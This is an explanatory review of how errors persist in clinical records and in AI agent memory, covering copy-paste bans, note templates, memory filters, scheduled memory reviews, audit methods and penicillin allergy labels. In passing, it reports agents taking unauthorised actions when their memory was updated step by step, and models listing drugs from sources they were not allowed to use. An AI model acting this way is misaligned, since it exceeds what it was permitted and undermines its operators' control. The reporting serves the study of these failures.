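| Local repair | 17 | 7,375 | 16 | 8,676 |
| Rebuilding | 18 | 9,717 | 16 | 11,607 |

In earlier tests, the revision step used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens with local repair than with rebuilding. But the whole process still used about four times as many tokens as rereading, because the model first had to create the memory and then read it for every list. The records were only a few hundred tokens long, and the facts and summaries were longer than the documents they came from.

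More use doesn't necessarily make up for this. Let F be the extra tokens that memory costs at the start and during the revision, and u the extra tokens for each later use. After k later uses, the difference in cost is roughly

F + k × u.

Memory can become more efficient than rereading only if u is negative, meaning the memory is shorter to read than the documents. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, method and record size, u was positive, so rereading remained more efficient however often the model made a list. In the other combination, F was 8,213 and u was −12.6, so memory would have become more efficient after about 652 uses.

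### Longer records

Chu then lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding the same patients' laboratory results, vital signs and nursing charts. At that length, memory became cheaper than rereading everything once it had been used 2 to 14 times.

| Method | Uses until cheaper, Qwen | Uses until cheaper, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | 3 | 2 |
| Local repair | 7 | 3 |
| Rebuilding | 14 | 5 |

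At the two longest record lengths, 225 of the 520 extractions from added documents stopped early at an output limit. The missing information made the memory shorter, which accounts for part of the saving. Chu expects that full extraction would have delayed the point where memory became cheaper.

Rereading only the pharmacy records used the fewest tokens at every length. With the longest records, it used about 5% as many tokens as rereading everything. Chu also limited local repair to facts from permitted sources when the model made its list, but each list still used about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many tokens as rereading the same sources.

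This advantage was largely built into the experiment because none of the added documents mattered for the task. It also depends on knowing in advance which sources to open. That is easy for a medication list, but much harder if someone asks an agent why a team abandoned a design six months ago. The relevant records there may run to many thousands of tokens, a case Chu didn't test.

Prices also matter, because many providers charge less for text that repeats the start of the previous prompt. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, none of the three memory methods would beat full rereading within 20 uses with Qwen. Chu also cites a contrary result from Mishra and Mishra, who found that replaying a full transcript was never the most cost-effective choice for their agents. However, a transcript includes every outdated exchange, while Chu's method reads only the current documents.

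### Mostly null results on accuracy

Chu found that no method was clearly more accurate than the others. None of the 288 lists written after a withdrawal included the withdrawn drug, but every method had removed the document or the facts based on it before the model wrote the list. When another permitted document also listed the drug, each method kept the drug, as He and Yu's rule would require, for 18 or 19 of the 20 patients.

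Chu had predicted that models would list more drugs from sources the task didn't permit when they used memory than when they reread. Qwen listed such a drug for at most 2 of 20 patients when it used memory and for none when it reread. Mistral did so for 1 to 4 patients when it used memory and for 4 when it reread. Neither difference was significant.

Rereading did better when a document changed the strength of a drug, as the earlier figures for 13 patients showed. In all 18 cases where a model missed the new strength after a repair or rebuild, the correct value was in its prompt, so repair had not failed. In 16 of those cases, the model had left the drug off its list before the change.

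Two further methods show why repair has to include a replacement. When Chu left the old facts in memory, both models listed the outdated strength for 8 of 13 patients. When the program removed the affected facts without replacing them, neither model ever listed the new strength.

A follow-up study tested whether rereading picked up more changes, using both models on one group of 8 patients and another of 11. None of the four planned comparisons was significant. In two comparisons, the methods differed for four patients, always in favour of rereading, which would happen by chance one time in 16 (p = 0.0625). A fifth such patient would have made the result significant, so rereading may have an advantage that the study was too small to confirm.

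Both models had about seven billion parameters. Chu later tried a model with 32 billion and found a significant advantage for rereading in two of three comparisons, though only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. These comparisons were exploratory and reused patients from earlier tests. Stronger models might miss fewer facts in their prompts, which would narrow the gap, but a long memory would still take more computation to read than a short document.

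Rereading is therefore the better default for short records that still exist. Provenance helps even if the agent never repairs anything, because it shows which document to reread.

### Correct links to wrong or misread sources

A correct link can lead to a source that is wrong. Tsou and colleagues describe an infant with fever and a rash who had recently been in a country where tuberculosis was common, but whose first note recorded no exposure to the disease. Clinicians copied this statement at later visits for two weeks, until emergency doctors found that the child had tuberculous meningitis, which caused lasting harm. With a perfect provenance record, each reader could have traced the statement to the first note, but that note contained the same error, so a doctor would have had to ask the family about travel to correct it.

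He and Yu accept this limit. They treat support and truth as separate questions, because even a signed message from a known sender can be mistaken.

An entry can also be wrong even though its source is right. In the metoprolol example, "takes metoprolol" links to the correct pharmacy record, but that record contains only an order. Chu notes that the intensive care database also records orders, not whether the patient received the drug. The chemotherapy patient's notes had even weaker support, because nobody ordered the heparin in her plan. A provenance record should therefore show what kind of event the source documents, such as a plan, an order or a dose given.

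Models may also ignore a correct link. In Chu's early tests on short records, an added treatment record mentioned a drug that the task didn't allow the model to use, and the drug entered memory as a medication fact in 48 runs. The model still listed the drug in 10 of these runs, even though the prompt showed each fact's source and which sources the model could use. A program that removed such facts from the prompt would have prevented this.

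Links also have to cover what the agent did, because it can relearn a deleted rule from logs of tasks where it applied that rule. If each log names the rules in use at the time, the agent can exclude those logs when it writes new rules.

In the "PE" case, a direct link to the earliest entry would have saved the emergency physician a search through years of notes. But he searched only because the patient contradicted the record.

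## Limiting what is written and kept

Tracing and repair deal with errors already in the record. Hospitals and agent developers have also tried to keep doubtful text out, or to remove it by a fixed rule.

### A hospital that refused to save copied notes

In July 2016, the Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei set its software to refuse any progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier ones. *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records potentially improves healthcare quality* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the six months before the change with the two and a half years after it. Its readmission figures count patients who returned with the same disease.

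| Period | Prevalence of copying | Readmitted within 14 days | Discharge summaries finished within 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2016 (before) | 35.7% | 3.5% | 93.7% |
| July 2016–May 2017 | 26.6% | 2.7% | 90.6% |
| June–September 2017 | 22.8% | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| Rest of 2017 and 2018 | 21.8% | 0.8% | 92.6% |

Deaths in hospital and length of stay didn't change. Grattan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that banning copy and paste reduces readmissions, but it is weak evidence for that.

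There was no comparison hospital, so the rule's effect can't be separated from that of other changes, such as the hospital's introduction of electronic medication notes for inpatients in 2017. Copying was also falling by about 2.1% a month before the rule took effect, while the hospital was training its staff. If that trend had continued, copying would have reached about 21% by the last period (35.7 × 0.979²⁵ ≈ 21), almost exactly the observed level. The refusal to save notes may therefore have added little, although the projection is based on only six months and the training was part of the policy.

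The timing is also odd, because readmissions were far lower from June to September 2017 than in the previous period, even though copying rose by 2.8 percentage points a month. A three-quarters fall in readmissions is also more than one would expect from better notes alone. Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether the notes had become more accurate or whether doctors spent more time examining patients.

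Grattan and colleagues add that bans haven't curbed copying for long. In Taipei, copying rose again after about a year, and it peaked in 2018 around the Chinese New Year and when new interns arrived. But average copying was lowest in the last period, so whether the fall lasted is less doubtful than how much of it the rule caused.

Such a rule also measures how much of the text is new rather than whether it is accurate. It would reject an accurate note about a patient whose condition hadn't changed, but accept a false sentence that nobody had written before. It would also allow "moves all extremities" if the doctor had rewritten enough of the rest of the note.

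### Why a ban could scatter information

To support their warning that a ban on copying could scatter information, Steinkamp and colleagues compared types of note. Most types had either a lot of duplication or a lot of scatter, where a reader must open many notes to find much new text. Surgical reports had little of either, probably because each describes a single event and nobody has to update it.

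This comparison doesn't show what happens when a hospital bans copying, but the concern is reasonable. If a doctor records on Monday why the team stopped a drug, and nobody may copy the explanation into later notes, a colleague who needs it on Friday has to know to open Monday's note.

Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit, with a history of earlier versions. An agent's memory file already works much like this. Errors need correcting in only one copy, but a wrong edit reaches every later reader, so what is written to the file matters a great deal.

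### A template that imports less

Hospitals can also change what a new note starts with. Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, tested a new template and a lecture on note-writing with interns at four American university hospitals. The template imported little data automatically. Interns had to type the physical examination and were prompted to name the day's relevant laboratory results instead of pasting all of them. They could choose whether to use the template, and they used it for 70% of the later notes.

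The researchers graded 200 notes from autumn 2013 and 199 from spring 2014.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Includes only relevant results and removes old ones | 29% | 63% |
| Mentions the discharge plan or expected stay | 47% | 78% |
| Copied from another doctor's note | 14% | 5% |
| Average length (three hospitals) | 361 lines | 265 lines |
| Average time signed (three hospitals) | 3:27 pm | 2:10 pm |

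The average accuracy score rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5. The fall in copying from other doctors wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.36).

The quality scores are the weakest part of the evidence. The graders were teaching doctors involved in the study who knew which notes came after the change, and they agreed poorly with each other, scoring 0.14 on the main quality score, where 1 means perfect agreement. The interns also had about six months more experience by spring. Note length and signing time, which don't depend on opinion, both improved. Spring notes that used the template were shorter and finished earlier than those that didn't, though careful interns may have been more likely to choose it.

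Results varied between hospitals. At the University of Iowa, 79% of the later notes used the template, but overall quality didn't improve significantly. The two hospitals that had designed the template improved the most.

Grattan and colleagues found that notes in their intensive care unit were longer and contained more templated text on busy days. This is consistent with Kahn's result, because ordinary templates fill notes with imported data and Kahn's was designed to avoid that. Grattan and colleagues also doubt that one lecture can outweigh the daily pressure to finish quickly, and they suggest repeated training with simulated cases.

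*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes a template in which each section has links that open the relevant data in a panel beside the note. The doctor can read the results there and write only an interpretation of them in the note. The links disappear when the doctor publishes the note, so later readers can't use them to check the interpretation.

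### Why agents repeat bad examples

Agents can also learn from records of earlier tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how the choice of records to keep affects later work. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

- **Health records:** the agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about a hospital database.
- **Driving:** the agent predicted a safe path for a car over the next few seconds, in 2,000 situations.
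- **Network security:** the agent identified the type of attack, if any, in 1,200 samples of network traffic.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 saved examples. For every new task, it retrieved one to four similar examples and used them as a guide. It could then save the new task with its own answer.

The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this pattern "experience following". For the health records agent, they measured it with software that detects copied code. The pattern isn't a fault by itself, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

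A second experiment, in the driving test, shows the harm more directly. The agent retrieved the same examples, but the researchers replaced its own stored answers with correct ones. Among agents that saved everything, the one with corrected answers did better, and its lead grew over time. Without the corrections, a wrong path served as an example for the next task, and the agent then saved the new wrong path as another example. When the researchers instead added random errors to the starting examples, performance fell sharply within 500 tasks, even though the agent saved nothing new.

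### Saving everything or only good answers

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
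| Answers that matched the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing in two of the three tests and made almost no difference in the third. Saving only correct answers was best in all three.

Under the strictest rule, which the paper calls "human evaluation", a program, not a person, compared each answer with the known solution. A working agent wouldn't have that solution, so the last row is closer to an upper limit than to what a company could expect from human reviewers.

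The language model's approval was much less reliable. For health records, it was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. By the end, the agent had saved about 1,780 new answers, but only about 750 of all its answers were correct, so more than half of those it saved must have been wrong. Even so, this filter more than doubled accuracy compared with saving everything.

In the driving test, a model judged whether each path was acceptable, using a separate prompt with an instruction to tolerate "minimal forward movements". With this judge, the agent did worse than if it had saved nothing.

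### Deleting records by rule

The same researchers tested two rules for deleting records. One removed those that the agent had rarely retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. Once the agent had used a record about five times, the other rule deleted it if the tasks it had helped with had gone badly on average. They also tested a combination of the two. The paper's formula for it would delete only records that met both conditions, but the reported memory sizes make sense only if meeting either one was enough.

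In this table, "strict" means using the known solutions to decide what to add and which results were bad, and "model" means using a language model to decide.

| Deletion rule | Health records, strict | Health records, model | Network security, strict | Network security, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 31.4% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Rarely used | 39.0% | 30.3% | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Bad results | 42.7% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 53.1% |
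| Combined | 42.9% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 53.8% |

Deleting records with bad results raised accuracy in network security by 4.3 points when the results were judged correctly, but lowered it by 7.6 points when a language model judged them. A judge that makes mistakes can let in bad records and then remove good ones.

Deleting rarely used records reduced accuracy only slightly and saved a lot of space, shrinking memory from 1,012 records to 302 in the strict health records test. This kind of deletion suits examples better than facts, because a similar example can often replace a deleted one. Like automatic expiry, it could delete a fact that matters but rarely comes up, such as an allergy.

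Even if every result is judged correctly, a correct example can be mistaken for a faulty one when the agent retrieves it mainly for hard tasks, which it fails more often.

### Checking a fact before storing it

A filter for facts can check whether the source supports them. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) ask a model five times how strongly the source supports a proposed entry, on a scale from 0 to 1, and store the entry if the average is at least 0.7. Filters that judge only whether an entry is new, recent or useful would miss many errors, because "Alice graduated in 2015" looks just as useful as the correct "Alice graduated in 2012".

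A test of the filter on real conversations used 50 facts from ten long dialogues, along with a false version of each that changed one detail, such as the country somebody had moved from. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, the filter accepted 29 of the 50 correct facts and 15 of the 50 false ones. It did better with Llama-3.3-70B, accepting 34 correct facts and 8 false ones. The filter rejected many correct facts because the speakers had only implied them or because the evidence was spread over many messages.

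On a second set of conversations, where speakers stated facts about themselves directly, Qwen accepted 38 of 41 correct facts but also 22 of 41 false ones. It was nearly perfect on short invented texts, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary use.

The researchers had put the correct facts in memory before the test on real conversations, so the test couldn't show how much the rejections would hurt an agent's answers. A false entry will also pass if its source is wrong.

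An imperfect filter can help a lot when most of the incoming material is bad. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small test with 10 correct facts and 40 misleading ones. A filter based on reputation kept all the correct facts and let in two to four misleading ones. Accuracy rose from 13% to 100% because the correct facts were now in the majority.

### Choosing how strict to be

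Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong, and its developer can choose between three invented filters.

| Filter | Wrong entries rejected | Correct entries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| Medium | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Strict | 90 of 100 | 360 of 900 |

Let W be the cost of storing a wrong entry and C the cost of losing a correct one. The total cost is

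W × (wrong entries stored) + C × (correct entries rejected).

If losing a correct entry costs $1, the best filter depends on W:

| Cost of a wrong entry | No filter | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $200 | **$149** | $170 | $380 |
| $5 | $500 | $359 | **$290** | $410 |
| $20 | $2,000 | $1,409 | $890 | **$560** |

A note about somebody's favourite font might belong in the first row and a permission to spend money in the last, so a single threshold for the whole memory would be wrong for at least one of them. Cerruti and colleagues tested a strict source filter on stored permissions, and it had the same trade-off.

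If the filter can estimate the probability s that an entry is correct, the best threshold follows directly. Storing the entry has an expected cost of (1 − s) × W, and rejecting it has an expected cost of s × C. The agent should therefore store it if

s > W / (W + C).

With C = $1, the threshold is 0.67 when W is $2, 0.83 when W is $5 and 0.95 when W is $20. These thresholds work only if the estimates are accurate, so that about 80% of entries with a score of 0.8 are correct. A model's rating of how well a text supports a claim may not be accurate in this way. Zhang and Li compared thresholds only on their short invented texts, so the best threshold for real conversations is unknown.

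Whether a filter is worth using also depends on the share of entries that are wrong. In their test with Qwen, the filter rejected 35 of 50 false facts (70%) and 21 of 50 correct ones (42%). If only 10% of 1,000 entries were false, the same filter would reject 70 false entries and 378 correct ones. It would then be worth using only if keeping a false entry did at least 5.4 times as much harm as losing a correct one.

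A developer can also reduce the harm from rejecting a fact. If the agent keeps its raw records, it can still find the fact later, but only if something prompts it to search them. The agent could also keep a doubtful entry in memory, labeled as needing a check before the agent acts on it.

### Scheduled memory reviews

Some developers now offer to clean up memory between sessions, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Anthropic announced its version, called dreaming, in May 2026 for agents that run on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a review works as follows:

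1. The developer selects a memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions.
2. Claude reads them and writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has noticed across sessions.
3. The developer can inspect the new store, use it or delete it. The old store stays unchanged.

Developers can steer the review with general instructions, such as telling it to focus on coding style. Telling it to correct a particular sentence usually has no effect, so developers have to make those corrections by hand. They can also let reviews update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

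That announcement gives one result for dreaming. Harvey, a company that uses Claude for legal work, found in its own tests that completion rates rose about sixfold. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 5% to 30% or from 15% to 90%. The agents had remembered things like workarounds for certain file types, so they may have improved because they knew more, not because their memories contained fewer errors.

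There appears to be no independent evidence that these reviews reduce errors. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), which proposes a rival system, objects that Anthropic's feature doesn't test whether the new memory works better for future questions. Anthropic's documentation describes no such test. The paper's description of the deletions as permanent is misleading, since the original store remains available.

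In *Can an LLM dream?*, the nearest outside test, nightly rewriting of clean input made an agent's answers less accurate. That test used a different system with a size limit based on how much people remember, and the limit may account for some of the lost accuracy.

Dreaming has a likely advantage over repeatedly rewriting a summary because Claude can consult the original transcripts. In tests by Cerruti and colleagues, agents took far fewer unauthorised actions when their memory was rebuilt from the full history than when it was updated step by step. But the transcripts also include what the agent did while it believed something false, and the latest value isn't always the right one. Since the old store is kept, a developer could run the same tasks with both stores and count the errors before adopting the new store.

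## Which audits find errors in carried-forward records

Comparing two memory stores by their errors requires an audit, a deliberate search for wrong entries. Suppose a store holds 1,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. If an audit flags 60 entries and 45 of them are wrong, it has found 45% of the errors and raised 15 false alarms. Running the audit takes computation, and checking the false alarms takes someone's time. The audit is worth this effort only if it improves later decisions, which it won't do if the agent never uses the 45 corrected entries.

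The share of errors an audit finds is hard to measure in a real store because nobody knows how many errors it contains. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, therefore used known errors in a personal collection of notes, rules and scripts that three AI tools edited every day. The known errors were 47 outdated statements, all corrected in October 2026. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took a copy from just before the corrections, planted 20 more errors in it, and had three Claude models each search it three times.

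| Model | Real outdated statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

In every run, at least 93% of the findings were correct, so false alarms were a minor problem. But even the best model missed half of the errors on the list. The models probably found an even smaller share of all the errors in the records, because the list included only errors that somebody had already found, 22 of them with an earlier model audit. Opus did worse than Sonnet, possibly because it passed its reading to smaller Haiku models.

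*When Memory Lies* (2026) tested how agents decided where to move on a simulated grid with deadly holes when their memory of the grid was outdated. GPT-4o died in 74% of runs when it relied on this memory and in 28% when it had none. In three other models, checking each entry before using it cut deaths by 38% to 45% compared with relying on the memory unchecked. But Claude and Qwen did about as well or better with no memory, so a fair test of an audit should include a no-memory condition.

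Six kinds of audit differ in the errors they can find.

| Audit | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring duplicated text | Passages that nobody has reworded | Errors in new or paraphrased text, and omissions |
| Checking a sample against a reference standard | Entries that disagree with their source | Most rare errors, and errors in the source itself |
| Planting known errors | Kinds of error that the agent or auditor overlooks | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |
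| Paired runs that change one stage of memory | Whether writing, searching or answering causes failures | Which entries in a live store are wrong |
| Tracing a failure to its cause | The step behind a known failure | Errors that have not yet caused a visible failure |
| Review by the person described | False personal facts, and events that never happened | Anything the person doesn't know or misremembers |

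### Duplicated text and random samples

Software can measure duplication in every note a hospital holds, but it flags copied text whether or not the text is wrong. Since copying was only weakly linked to errors in the intensive care notes, ranking notes by duplication would barely help a reviewer choose which to read. It might work better to flag only notes whose physical examination is copied entirely from another author. Grattan and colleagues found this in 10% of the notes, and a supervisor could reasonably ask whether those residents had examined their patients.

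Checking a random sample against a reference standard measures errors directly. If a share p of all entries is wrong, a sample of n entries contains no error with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
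| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An auditor who checks 299 entries and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Fewer checks are enough for a small store. If four of its 400 entries are wrong, checking 211 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, because the sample covers more than half the store.

The rule holds only if the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 598 entries instead of 299, because the rate of detectable errors is 0.5% rather than 1%.

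Auditing a sample also leaves most errors in place, though it estimates how many there are. If one entry in 10,000 is a false permission to spend money, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. Every entry that could do this much damage needs to be checked.

Sampling memory entries can't reveal omissions, since a missing entry is never in the sample. To find omissions, the auditor has to sample the log instead, for example by picking 50 events and checking whether each one is in memory.

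Developers can also check an automatic filter by sampling its decisions. For *MemGuard* (2026), two annotators reviewed 800 decisions about whether an agent could reuse the record of a past task. They found that the filter had wrongly accepted 60 records. Other safeguards would have held back 38 of these, leaving 22 that the agent could have treated as good examples. The annotators initially disagreed on 76 cases, more than the number of wrong acceptances, so a single reviewer could have reached a quite different error rate.

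### Planted errors

An auditor who plants errors knows exactly how many there are to find. Jiang and colleagues did this to follow wrong values through an assistant's memory, as follows:

1. They chose a question that the assistant answered correctly.
2. They changed the relevant record so that it gave a plausible wrong answer, and checked that other questions about the same conversation still worked.
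3. In a separate control run, they only reordered the sentences in that record.
4. They let the assistant process the rest of the conversation in both runs, then asked the question again.

Most of the wrong values remained at the end, and 97% of the wrong answers they led to cited the altered record as evidence. An auditor who checks only whether an answer has a source in memory would pass nearly all of these answers.

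A wrong value raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points if no other record held the correct fact, but by only 10 points if one did.

The control run mattered because models vary from one run to the next. Across all types of error planted in memory, 267 answers became wrong. In 55 of them, the change was due to chance or also occurred in the control run. Without the control, Jiang and colleagues would have blamed about a fifth of the failures on the wrong cause.

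They also tested whether a small model could audit its own memory on ordinary questions without being told which answers were wrong. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, almost one for every two it fixed. Reports on audits that change memory automatically should include both the number of errors corrected and the number introduced.

People also miss planted problems. In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014), 116 doctors in training each had ten minutes to review the record of an invented intensive care patient. Each record contained 14 safety problems, such as an antibiotic dose too high for failing kidneys. The doctors found 39% of them on average. Afterwards, an instructor showed them what they had missed and where to look. When 25 of them later reviewed a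 different patient, they found about 63%. Many of the problems were dangerous trends or wrong doses rather than false statements in notes, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well doctors would check copied text.

An auditor's detection rate on planted errors can overstate how well it finds real ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the planted errors and about 23 of the real ones per run. If it had found real errors at the same rate, there would be about 29 of them (23 / 0.8), but the list of real errors alone contained 47.

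A model's score also depends on which errors are planted. Across the nine runs, the three models caught every wrong timetable for an automatic job, because another file contradicted it, so a test with only those errors would have given all three a perfect score. They caught only a third of the false descriptions of what a script does, and a third of the outdated deadlines.

### Changing one stage of memory

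A planted error shows whether a fault reaches the answer. Paired runs can show which part of the memory system is responsible for failures that arise by themselves. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a test called AgingBench for this purpose. They distinguish four kinds of decline:

- **Compression:** the system drops a detail when it writes or rewrites its memory.
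- **Interference:** the detail is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out.
- **Revision:** a fact changes, and the agent gives an old version.
- **Maintenance:** facts disappear after somebody changes the system, for example by replacing the model that writes the memory.

The main test used invented 50-session histories in settings such as research, software planning and personal scheduling. The researchers asked questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and a program checked the answers against a key. To test maintenance, they replaced the model that writes the memory at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the original model.

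To locate a fault, they asked the same questions under three conditions. Let A be the agent's normal accuracy. Let B be its accuracy when a perfect search returns the right entries from the agent's own memory, and C its accuracy when it receives the relevant passages from the original history. In B and C, the agent also sees the competing values, so it still has to choose between them. Then:

- **Search error** = B − A
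- **Writing error** = C − B
- **Answering error** = 1 − C

If A is 50%, B is 70% and C is 95%, then searching accounts for 20 points, writing for 25 and answering for 5. A better model for answering questions could gain at most 5 points, so the developer should first improve how the system writes and searches its memory. Zhu and colleagues use the result to identify the stage where errors likely arise, not to calculate each stage's exact share.

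These are the losses for five of the ten memory systems, using GPT-6-luna:

| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Agent edits its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Rewritten summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
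| Consolidated memory | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |

The consolidated memory rarely returned an outdated version of a changed fact, but it lost almost every fact that had never changed. It would have scored best of the five in an audit that covered only recent changes.

No system was best on all four measures, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but some came close. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent that edited its own notes lost at most 4 points on any measure, and SimpleMem lost at most 6.

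A newer model doesn't always preserve more facts. In the consolidated memory, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. When another model took over from Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the loss grew by 64 points. These results are a reason to audit memory again after changing the model, even if the new one scores higher on other tests.

The wording of the questions also affects what an audit finds. Accuracy fell when the researchers turned direct questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym" without naming it. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and the model asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of the wrong replies. Xiao and colleagues used direct questions to uncover false statements that didn't appear in ordinary replies. Direct questions help a model find what it has stored, whether true or false. An audit therefore needs direct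 questions to test what is in memory and tasks to test whether the agent uses it.

AgingBench needs a history with known answers, so a developer can use it to compare memory systems but not to find the wrong entries in a live one. It tests for facts the system lost, confused or failed to update, but doesn't plant statements that were false from the start.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Once an agent has made a visible mistake, an auditor can work out which step caused it. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation in four memory systems, along with its input and output text. They then labelled each of 160 failures with its earliest decisive error, which is the first faulty step whose correction would have led to the right answer if every later step had worked properly. If a system stores a preference correctly, overwrites it in March and gives a wrong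 answer in June, the decisive error is the overwriting.

MemTrace uses a language model to find that step. It finds the original messages relevant to the question and its correct answer, then follows them forward through the system until it reaches an operation that loses or distorts the information. A variant searches the log by keyword instead of following links. The table compares both with a model that tries to read the whole log at once. All three use GPT-5.4.

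| Method | Correct step | Correct type of error | Tokens per failure | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log at once | 19% | 52% | 1.2 million | 0.9 minutes |
| Following links | 38% | 54% | 1.9 million | 4.1 minutes |
| Searching the log | 46% | 54% | 0.3 million | 1.0 minute |

The search variant found the right step most often and used the fewest tokens, but it was wrong more than half the time. Following links worked better when the model also had information about which messages contained the answer and how the memory system worked. This information raised accuracy from 44% to 58% on three of the four systems.

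Tracing can guide repairs even when it is unreliable. Deng and colleagues used it to decide which of a memory system's prompts to rewrite, and the system's score rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote prompts without tracing, the score fell to 44.7%.

Tracing an error requires a known failure, its correct answer, and a log that starts before anything went wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory research, notes that without provenance an auditor can inspect only an entry's current content. The log should also cover deleted entries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* kept the identifiers of deleted rules, so its audit could still connect new rules to old ones.

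### What patients find in their notes

Some errors can be spotted only by the person the record describes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients of three American health systems who could read their doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those called it somewhat or very serious.

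One patient had been sober for six years, but the record still listed social drinking. Another found a tenfold error in a dose that a doctor was using for an infusion. Among 356 "very serious" mistakes that the researchers could classify, 98 concerned a diagnosis, 85 the medical history and 50 medicines or allergies. Another 24 concerned the physical examination. Some patients said that a recorded examination had never taken place, which a reviewer with only the chart could not have known.

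The 21% is the share of readers who reported a mistake, so it doesn't give the error rate per note. Among patients who had read only one note, 10% reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Only 22% of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Bell and colleagues didn't check the reports against other evidence.

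Smaller surveys found lower rates. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 18% of 445 British patients had noticed errors in their records. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 12% of 210 patients had, but warns that some reports may be disagreements with a doctor rather than errors. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, about 36% of the 1,655 comments that patients had left in their records concerned errors, missing information or disagreements, and patients often explained how to correct the text.

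How many errors this kind of review finds also depends on the reader. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 26% of patients with a master's degree or doctorate reported a mistake, compared with 12% of those with no education beyond high school. Their notes may have been equally accurate, in which case the less educated patients missed more errors. An agent's users will probably differ in the same way, so when a user reports no mistakes, that is weak evidence that her entries are correct.

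### Testing the fact itself

If a patient says she is allergic to penicillin and all her records list the allergy, comparing them won't reveal a mistake. A doctor can instead check for the allergy with a skin test or a supervised dose of the drug.

Most penicillin allergy labels turn out to be wrong when tested. *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care* reports that 84 of 87 patients tested in one programme had no allergy. At a clinic in Auckland, 483 supervised doses caused no allergic reaction and 17 did, according to *Penicillin Allergy De-labeling Results in Significant Changes in Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns*. *Comparing pharmacists versus allergists in low-risk penicillin allergy delabelling* reports that testers in Hong Kong removed 291 of 311 labels, and that pharmacists and allergists did equally well.

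Doctors often choose patients who seem unlikely to react, so these figures don't mean that more than nine in ten of all penicillin labels are false. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*, covered 42 studies and 6,269 patients. Of these patients, 80% lost the label, but the share ranged from 32% to 99% between studies.

An accurate test achieves little if few people take it. The primary care programme contacted 1,284 patients, and only 110 had their label removed, some after a review of their history rather than a test.

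Removed penicillin allergy labels can also return. *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* (Monday, Goteti and colleagues, 2022) followed 81 patients for 8 to 16 months after a specialist nurse had removed the label. Staff put it back for 19 of them (23%), after a median of 94 days. Only one of the 19 had had a reaction. In 18 cases, the new entry didn't mention the earlier assessment. The restored label then appeared in a median of 17 further notes per patient.

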